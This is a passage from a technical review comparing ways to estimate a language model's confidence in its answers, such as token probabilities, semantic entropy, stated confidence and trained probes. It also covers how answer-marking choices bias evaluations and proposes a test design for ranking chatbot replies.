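The researchers tested first-token confidence on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.82. Semantic agreement, the share of ten extra sampled answers that meant the same as the original, reached 0.79, but it took about eleven times as much computation to generate the answers and more to compare their meanings. Confidence that the models stated as a number reached 0.70. First-token confidence had a statistically clear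 lead over semantic agreement in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so it is safer to conclude that it did about as well with much less computation. Combining the two raised the AUROC by only 0.02, which suggests that they mostly pick up the same uncertainty.

The study didn't include the lowest-token score. Qiao and colleagues also got 0.82 for that score on PopQA, but they used different models and another way of marking answers, so the matching figures are no evidence that the two scores are equally good. The scores should fail on different answers. If a model assigns high probability to the answer being a king called Henry but splits it among several Henrys, the first token may have a high probability and the number after it a low one. The lowest-token score would reflect that uncertainty, but first-token confidence would not. On the other hand, an odd word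 late in a correct answer can reduce the lowest-token score without affecting first-token confidence.

The researchers tested the method only with 100 candidate tokens per position, but OpenAI's service returns at most 20. They don't expect the method to catch confident falsehoods, and its performance on long texts is unknown.

For long texts, the LM-Polygraph study tested uncertainty measures on individual claims. Models wrote biographies of 100 people in English, Arabic, Russian or Chinese, and GPT-4 split them into claims and judged whether each claim was supported. The table gives the average AUROC over five combinations of model and language.

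| Measure, applied to one claim | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.69 |
| Probability of the claim's tokens multiplied together | 0.60 |
| Model's probability that the claim is true | 0.59 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.57 |
| Perplexity | 0.57 |

The benchmark covers almost 30 measures but not the lowest-token score. The most similar measure it includes is highest token entropy, which also depends on a single uncertain position and performed only slightly better than guessing.

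Claim-conditioned probability, the best of the five, replaces individual tokens with the model's other candidates and checks whether the claim's meaning changes. If the model writes that someone "chairs" a board and its next choice was "leads", the alternative is no cause for concern, but a different person's name would be. The boosting method of Dinh and Niehues can't make this distinction. Claim-conditioned probability requires the candidates' probabilities and a way to compare meanings, and with an AUROC of 0.69, it still gives many false claims high scores.

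### Sampling several answers

If a share s_c of the sampled answers has meaning c, a simple version of semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c s_c \log s_c$$

If eight of ten answers name Canberra as Australia's capital and two name Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.50. If all ten name Canberra, the entropy is 0, even if each answer is worded differently. Rare wording therefore doesn't raise the entropy, which is the main advantage over the lowest-token score. This version only counts answers, so it needs only their text and works with any chatbot. Another version weights the answers by their probabilities.

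This method takes a lot of computation. After the model generates ten answers, comparing them with one another can take 45 comparisons by a second model. Kapoor and colleagues note that a temperature of zero makes all the samples identical, so the model looks certain of everything. The method also misses any error that the model repeats. If all ten answers were Sydney, the entropy would again be 0.

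Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues tested whether the extra answers are worth generating, using two open models on question answering, mathematics, translation and summaries. The scores use the same scale as the test of the length correction, where 0 means no better than discarding outputs at random and 1 is the best possible result. The columns give the output length in characters.

| Measure | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
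|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Average agreement between samples | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

For very short outputs, the measures that need little compute were at least as good as sampling. For outputs of about 86 characters or more, sampling was clearly better. Length may not be the whole reason, because the tasks also differ between columns, and the shortest outputs are mostly answers to multiple-choice questions. In Qiao and colleagues' short-answer tests, semantic entropy did no better than the lowest-token score, which is consistent with the table's results for short outputs.

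Sampling doesn't always rank answers well, though. On exam questions with the answer choices removed, Kapoor and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing in meaning was well calibrated but separated right answers from wrong ones very weakly. With long replies, a second sample may also be no help in checking a claim from the first, because the two may mention different facts, as two biographies of the same person might.

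### Asking the model how sure it is

P(True), listed in the table of claims as the model's probability that the claim is true, requires one more call to the model. It avoids the wording problem because the verdict "True" is a single token, however long the answer is.

In the LM-Polygraph tests, P(True) was mostly no better than random. The researchers suggest that the models were too small, and cite earlier work in which P(True) beat the probability of the whole output for models with 70 billion parameters or more. Another possible reason is that the two models in the table of lengths had no training in following instructions, so a request to judge an answer was an unfamiliar kind of text. P(True) did better on biographies, where the models did have that training, but still averaged only 0.59.

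Verbalised confidence is even simpler, because the developer just asks the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase. This works when a service returns only text, and it uses a few extra tokens. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison with token probability. It tested nine models on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to answer with a letter and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the letter's probability, which for a one-token answer is the same as the lowest token probability.

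The last two columns show how often answers were right when the letter's probability was above or below the best cutoff for that model.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right above cutoff | Right below cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
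| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 84% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 78% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |

Token probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for every model, with an average AUROC of 0.77 against 0.58. The models hardly varied their stated confidence, which was typically 90 or more and nearly always a multiple of 5. The probability of the answer letter was also high in most cases, but it was lower when the answer was wrong. The researchers chose the cutoffs on the same questions they used to test them, so the results in the last two columns are probably slightly better than they would be on new questions.

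GPT-4o's cutoff, rounded to a whole number, was 100%. Answers below it were right only 66% of the time, so even a slight drop from certainty meant a higher risk of error. The score ranked answers well but would mislead anyone who read it as a probability. All nine models tended to be overconfident, and the smaller ones were the worst calibrated. GPT-4o's average gap between token probability and accuracy was below 10 percentage points, but this is weak evidence of good calibration. GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, so assigning 100% to every answer would give a gap of only 11 points.

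The advantage of token probability shrank on questions from mainland China, where its AUROC was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, possibly because these models had seen little Chinese text. Entropy over the possible answer letters did about as well as the probability of the chosen letter. Perplexity over the whole reply did worse (0.77 against 0.84 for Llama 3.1 70B), presumably because the reply had to follow a template whose other words were unrelated to medicine.

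Stated confidence isn't always so far behind. Its AUROC was 0.12 below that of first-token confidence on PopQA and TriviaQA. With Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA, it reached 0.71, against 0.75 for the mean log-probability of the answer. When Goren and colleagues checked statements from biographies, stated confidence beat every log-probability score. In the LM-Polygraph tests of models that returned only text, it was the best measure on multiple-choice exam questions, though sampling beat it on CoQA and TriviaQA. The LM-Polygraph result doesn't contradict the medical one, because those tests had no token probabilities for comparison.

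*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tested whether a model's stated confidence is just a rough report of its token probabilities. The test used Gemma 3 27B and six summaries of the log-probabilities in each answer. The table gives the share of the variation in stated confidence that each summary could predict.

| Summary of the answer's log-probabilities | Variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 10.1% |
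| Mean | 8.4% |
| First token | 7.0% |
| Variance | 5.1% |
| Last token | 3.9% |
| Maximum | 2.5% |
| All six together | 10.0% |

The minimum was the best of the six measures, and adding the other five did not improve the prediction. But about 90% of the variation in the model's ratings remained unexplained. Some of that is noise, since the ratings from two separate runs had a correlation of only 0.63. The rest seems to come from something else the model has computed. Its internal values at the line break just after the answer predicted a further 38% of the variation.

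The researchers then copied those internal values from a question where the model had low confidence into one where it had high confidence, without changing the text. The model's stated confidence fell, and the opposite swap raised it. Copying the values one token later had no such effect. The model therefore seems to assess its answer before it reaches the request for a rating, using more than the token probabilities. The two scores overlap so little that combining them may help, as Sun and colleagues found with booking systems.

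### Training a separate judge

If a language model's internal values contain information about whether an answer is right, a second program can be trained to extract it. Kapoor and colleagues tried this with six open models. Their simplest version, a probe, is a small neural network that uses the values from the model's last layer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. In a stronger version, they also adjusted the language model by training a small set of added parameters, and asked it whether the answer was correct.

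The probe beat simpler measures on multiple-choice questions, but only the stronger version did well on open questions. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the baselines, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. The gain from a penalty that kept the adjusted model close to the original was almost entirely in calibration. It cut the ECE from 30% to 11% but raised the AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.72.

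Probes trained on multiple-choice questions did poorly on open-ended ones, though the stronger version did much better. A judge built on one model could also assess another's answers, and Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 did itself. With enough marked answers, a developer could therefore use an open model to judge a commercial one whose internals are hidden.

Kapoor and colleagues retrained the stronger version of these judges after replacing the real answers with incorrect ones but keeping the original marks. The retrained judge could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong, yet it did about as well as the ordinary probe. Some of a judge's success may therefore come from identifying hard questions, which helps in deciding which answers to check but not in choosing between two answers to the same question.

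The final table lists the measures before any recalibration, which would add the cost of marking some replies.

| Measure | Extra cost per reply | Access needed | Best-supported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-token score | Almost none | Log-probabilities of the written tokens | Ranking short answers that depend on one name, number or date; ranking code |
| Mean log-probability | Almost none | Log-probabilities of the written tokens | Ranking short answers |
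| Mean token entropy | Almost none | Probabilities of many candidate tokens | A weak warning on long factual text |
| First-token confidence | Almost none | Probabilities of up to 100 candidates at one position | Ranking short factual answers |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Splitting the text into claims and comparing meanings | Probabilities of candidate tokens | Finding doubtful claims in a biography |
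| Semantic entropy | Often ten more answers, plus comparisons | Text alone, or text and log-probabilities | Ranking answers of a sentence or more |
| P(True) | One more call | Probability of the verdict | Large models, after a test on the task |
| Verbalised confidence | A few tokens or one more call | Text alone | Services that return no log-probabilities |
| Trained judge | One more pass, after training on 1,000 or more marked answers | Internals of the model or of an open substitute | Long-term use on a familiar kind of question |

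## How should the link between confidence and quality be tested?

The AUROC of a confidence score depends on which replies were marked as good. Few researchers can read thousands of replies, so most use a formula or a second model to mark them. If the marking errors correlate with the confidence score, a test can show a strong link between confidence and quality where little exists, or hide a real one.

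### Marking that penalises long answers

One common formula, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. It combines precision (the fraction of the answer's words in that sequence) and recall (the fraction of the reference's words in it) into an F1 score. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", recall is 1 but precision is 1/6, so F1 is only 0.29. Many researchers count an answer as right only if its F1 is at least 0.5, and Qiao and colleagues used that cutoff in one of their two marking methods. With a one-word reference, a correct answer of n words has an F1 of 2/(n + 1), so every correct answer longer than three words counts as wrong.

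Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 40 of each are right. Length then doesn't predict correctness, so its AUROC is 0.5. But if the formula grades the short answers correctly and marks all the long ones wrong, 40 short answers count as right, and 10 short and 50 long ones count as wrong. Ranking the answers by shortness now gives an AUROC of 0.92. A confidence score that falls with length will therefore look better than it is, and one that rises with length will look worse.

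In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) applied eight uncertainty measures to four small models and four question sets, changing only how they marked the answers. The ranking of the measures changed with the marking method. Answer length alone competed well with the uncertainty measures when the researchers marked answers by shared words or similarity of meaning, but it came last when a model judged the answers. They didn't test the lowest token probability, but it also tends to fall as answers get longer.

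Random marking errors do less harm. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, work out the effect when each label has the same probability p of being wrong. If right and wrong answers are equally common, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1 - 2p)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + p$$

With 10% of labels wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 and one of 0.70 as 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but the better confidence score still has the higher AUROC.

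Length is the best-documented bias that labels and scores share, but Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could be another. If the reference is "doctor" and the model writes "physician", the rarer word may lower the token probability, and it also has no word overlap with the reference. The lowest-token score would then seem to have detected an error, even though the reply was correct.

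### Does length explain the lead on SQuAD and CoQA?

The lowest-token score beat perplexity by the most on SQuAD and CoQA, where the model answers from a passage and the reference answers are short. Those leads could be inflated if long answers were wrongly marked as errors. Vashurin and colleagues found on other tasks that long answers tend to look risky by the lowest-token score and safe by perplexity, so such marking could make the lowest-token score look better and perplexity look worse.

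This is an inference, but several results fit it. For Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, perplexity did much worse than guessing on both collections, as we would expect if many long, confident, correct answers were marked wrong. The lead also shrank, from 0.21 to 0.16 on SQuAD and from 0.22 to 0.18 on CoQA, when Qiao and colleagues marked answers by shared words instead of similarity of meaning. But that change doesn't isolate the effect of length, because both marking rules can penalise a long answer.

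The main evidence against a large effect is that the lowest-token score correlated only modestly with word count (0.22). But Qiao and colleagues calculated this correlation only among answers they had marked correct. If they wrongly marked many long answers incorrect, they left out the answers that matter here.

Length could also be a real sign of quality. A model that can't find the answer in the passage might write more, and if so, the part of a score's performance that comes from length is legitimate. Qiao and colleagues don't report an AUROC for word count alone, and they didn't compare the lowest-token score with perplexity on SQuAD and CoQA answers of similar length. Re-marking a few hundred of the answers by hand and adding word count as a baseline could settle much of the question.

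### Choosing a label that flatters a score

Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing the marking method after seeing the results. For each uncertainty measure, they picked the method that gave it the best result on question answering. They then compared its ranking under that method with its ranking under an average of several model judges. The table shows how often some of the measures ranked in the top three.

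| Measure | Average over judges | Most flattering marking |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-token score | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Total log-probability | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |

The lowest-token score gained more than any other measure in the study. When the judges' scores were averaged, it ranked in the top three less often than answer length did. A researcher could accidentally produce the same illusion by trying several marking methods and keeping the one that seemed to work.

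Answer length did better in Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests than in Santilli and colleagues' tests, where it came last when language models judged the answers. This is possibly because Ielanskyi and colleagues included models without chat training, which may give longer replies to questions they can't answer correctly. Whatever the reason, it isn't safe to assume that length will be a weak competitor.

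Some of the disagreement between marking methods came from faults in standard software. Widely used versions of two word-overlap formulas give a score of zero when either the model's answer or the reference answer is shorter than two words (for ROUGE-2) or four words (for BLEU). Most reference answers in these collections have one or two words, so even a perfect answer can score zero.

Ielanskyi and colleagues' first remedy is to use several judges, varying the model and the prompt. They calculate the AUROC under each judge and average the results. With a single judge, the AUROC could have a standard deviation of 0.04, so the true value behind a reported 0.70 might be anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.78. Using four judges roughly halved this uncertainty, and using more than ten made little further difference. Judging all the experiments cost about $40.

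They also recommend tests that don't require anyone to judge the answers. Confidence should fall when a question has no answer, or when researchers shuffle the words of the passage that contains the answer. These tests can rule out a bad confidence score, but a score could pass them and still fail to rank ordinary replies by quality.

The results of many experiments can be summarised with the Elo rating from chess. Each game compares two measures on one combination of model and task, and the measure with the higher AUROC wins. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one of winning the next game. The rating doesn't account for the margin of victory, so a measure that always won by 0.001 would get a very high rating.

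### Answers that a program can mark

Another of their remedies is to use tasks with an exact check. They ran computer programs against tests and had models write text under constraints that software could verify. The second task exposed a weakness in using models as judges. Judges are usually asked whether an answer means the same as the reference, but two very different texts can both meet the constraints. Only the largest judges, given a reworded prompt, ranked the uncertainty measures even roughly as the exact check did. Conversation has the same difficulty, since a good reply may have nothing in common with a reference reply.

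*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) extends exact marking to long answers. Its benchmark, SALT, has six main tasks, including multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output and swapping letters in a DNA sequence (A with T, C with G). Each problem has one correct long answer, so software can mark every number, letter or word without a judge. The researchers tested more than 50 models.

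SALT tests separately whether correct items score higher than incorrect ones across all answers and whether they do within a single answer. A pooled AUROC mixes the two. Within a single answer, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7, so their probabilities were often a poor guide to which items were wrong. Pooled results were clearly better for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than for single items. Summing the log-probabilities in each item or line gave the best ranking.

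Amit and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning versions of the same models, and also ordinary models with and without an instruction to think step by step. In relative terms, reasoning raised accuracy by 78% overall but lowered AUROC, a measure of how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, by 23%. A confidence score that works on an ordinary chatbot should therefore be tested again on its reasoning version.

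Exact labels can still be misleading. SALT compares items by position, so if a model leaves out one letter of a DNA sequence, most of the later letters count as wrong even if the model swapped each one correctly. This may partly explain why accuracy fell towards the end of answers. Amit and colleagues tried a looser alignment, which changed the results for some tasks. No program can check whether a reply was kind, interesting or worth reading, so SALT can support a claim about correctness but not about conversation in general.

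### Model judges and human raters

Santilli and colleagues checked their marking methods against people. Four raters marked each of 450 answers, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two raters each mark 90% of answers as correct, choosing at random, they will agree on 82% of answers on average. Kappa is 0 at that level and 1 for perfect agreement, so 91% agreement would give a kappa of 0.5. Language models used as judges agreed most closely with people. Word-overlap methods often did badly, and small changes to their cutoffs made a large difference.

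This is good evidence for model judges on short factual answers, but it has limits. All 450 answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, and the main judge was a larger model from the same family. The researchers left SQuAD out of the human check so that raters wouldn't have to read its passages, so the check provides little evidence about the dataset where length bias matters most here. They also told raters to ignore their own knowledge and compare each answer only with the reference, so a careful rater would have marked the correct answer wrong if the reference was out of date.

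A judge deciding whether two short answers mean the same thing also has little reason to reward length or style, and the judges' marks hardly depended on length. But when choosing the better of two chat replies, a judge or a person may well prefer the longer or smoother one. A preference for length would make the lowest-token score look worse than it is, while a preference for smooth, predictable wording would make it look better. Santilli and colleagues name writing style as a possible hidden bias of this kind, though they didn't test it.

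Who should judge the replies depends on the quality being tested. A person or a model can judge factual accuracy if they have a reliable source to check against. Both can probably judge relevance too, since the conversation contains the evidence. Interest and warmth depend on how people react, so people like the chatbot's intended users should rate them. A model can only predict those reactions, and a developer should check its predictions against human ratings for each new kind of conversation. Any model used as a judge should be different from the one that wrote the replies.

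### Checks that need no right answer

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that good calibration on a benchmark isn't enough. A score can be calibrated on the whole benchmark but badly wrong on one topic. They add coherence tests, which check whether a model's confidence figures could all belong to one consistent set of beliefs.

One test, used by Matta and colleagues, starts with two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They also ask the second step alone, with the director's name supplied. Anyone who can answer the full question can answer the second step, so confidence shouldn't be lower for the second step alone. With one reasoning model, it was lower for 31% of questions. Some of these failures were probably due to chance, because confidence was measured as the share of 16 sampled answers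 that agreed, which can easily be off by 0.1. The model's stated confidence failed the test only 5% of the time, but mainly because it was nearly 100% for everything.

Another test is to reword a question without changing its meaning. This changed the sampled confidence by 0.16 on average. A developer could adapt the test to the lowest-token score by writing two rewordings of each of 50 replies and scoring both with the model. If the scores of two rewordings typically differ by as much as the scores of good and bad replies, the score mostly measures wording. Comparing two rewordings is fairer than comparing one with the original, which has an advantage because the model chose its words.

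### A test for conversation

The following design tests whether the lowest-token score can rank one model's replies to the same message in open conversation.

1. Fix the settings. Record the model version, system prompt, sampling temperature and length limit, and take all log-probabilities at a temperature of 1. Decide which tokens to leave out before anyone sees a rating.
2. Collect several replies per prompt. For example, 200 prompts with five sampled replies each give 1,000 replies and 2,000 pairs that answer the same message. Include later turns as well as opening messages, and give all five replies the same conversation history.
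3. Rate separate qualities blind. At least three people should read each reply, in random order, without seeing its score. They should rate correctness, relevance, helpfulness and interest separately, and give an overall preference last. Report how well the raters agree, because no score can predict ratings that are mostly noise.
4. Calculate the baselines. Score every reply by its mean log-probability and by its length alone. Try length in both directions, since raters may prefer either long or short replies.
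5. Compare replies within each prompt. Take the pairs with different ratings and count how often the better-rated reply has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5, and easy prompts can't inflate the result.
6. Control for length. One way is to repeat the count using only pairs of similar length. Another is to fit an equation to all the ratings.
7. Report intervals. Resample whole prompts, not single replies, because replies to one prompt resemble each other. Calculate the difference between the lowest-token score and each baseline on every resample.
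8. Repeat the test on a model from another developer, with new prompts and the same choices as before.

For the sixth step, a simple equation is

$$r_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta m_{ij} + \gamma \log n_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where r_ij is the rating of reply j to prompt i, m_ij is its lowest-token score and n_ij is its number of tokens. The term α_i absorbs whatever makes replies to one prompt better or worse than replies to another, and ε_ij covers everything else. If β is clearly above 0, a higher score goes with a better rating even among replies of equal length. Adding the mean log-probability to the equation shows whether the minimum contributes anything beyond it. Adding the square of m_ij tests whether ratings peak in the middle, as they did for GPT-2's continuations of web text.

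The developer should publish the results with and without the length control. Longer replies are sometimes better, as Vashurin and colleagues found with news summaries, and the control would remove that real difference in quality.

With 200 prompts and no tied ratings, a useless score would usually fall between 0.47 and 0.53 by chance. With 50 prompts, the range would be about 0.44 to 0.56, which could hide a modest effect. Testing five qualities also makes a chance finding more likely, so the developer should name the most important one beforehand or adjust for the number of tests. When Qiao and colleagues compared lowest span confidence with the lowest-token score, 25 of 32 differences favoured their method, but only 19 remained significant after such an adjustment.

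Testing the average minimum score requires many models or system prompts, because each gives only one average.

### Which results would count for or against the score

Suppose the better-rated reply has the higher lowest-token score in 60% of pairs, with an interval from 57% to 63%. That would support the measure if it also clearly beat mean log-probability and length, and if the result held under the length control and on the second model. The claim should name the quality tested, such as relevance, because showing that the measure predicts one rating doesn't show that it predicts the others.

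A result near 50% with a narrow interval would be evidence against the score. So would a higher figure that disappears among replies of similar length, since token count would then work just as well. If mean log-probability matched the minimum's result, the minimum might still work, but there would be no reason to prefer it. If the relationship reversed on the second model, people would have to collect ratings for any new model before using the score on it.

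The score might also be higher for correct replies but lower for interesting ones. A developer could then use it to look for factual errors, but choosing the highest-scoring reply would make the chatbot duller. If the interval ran from 45% to 62%, the test would be inconclusive, and the developer would need more prompts.
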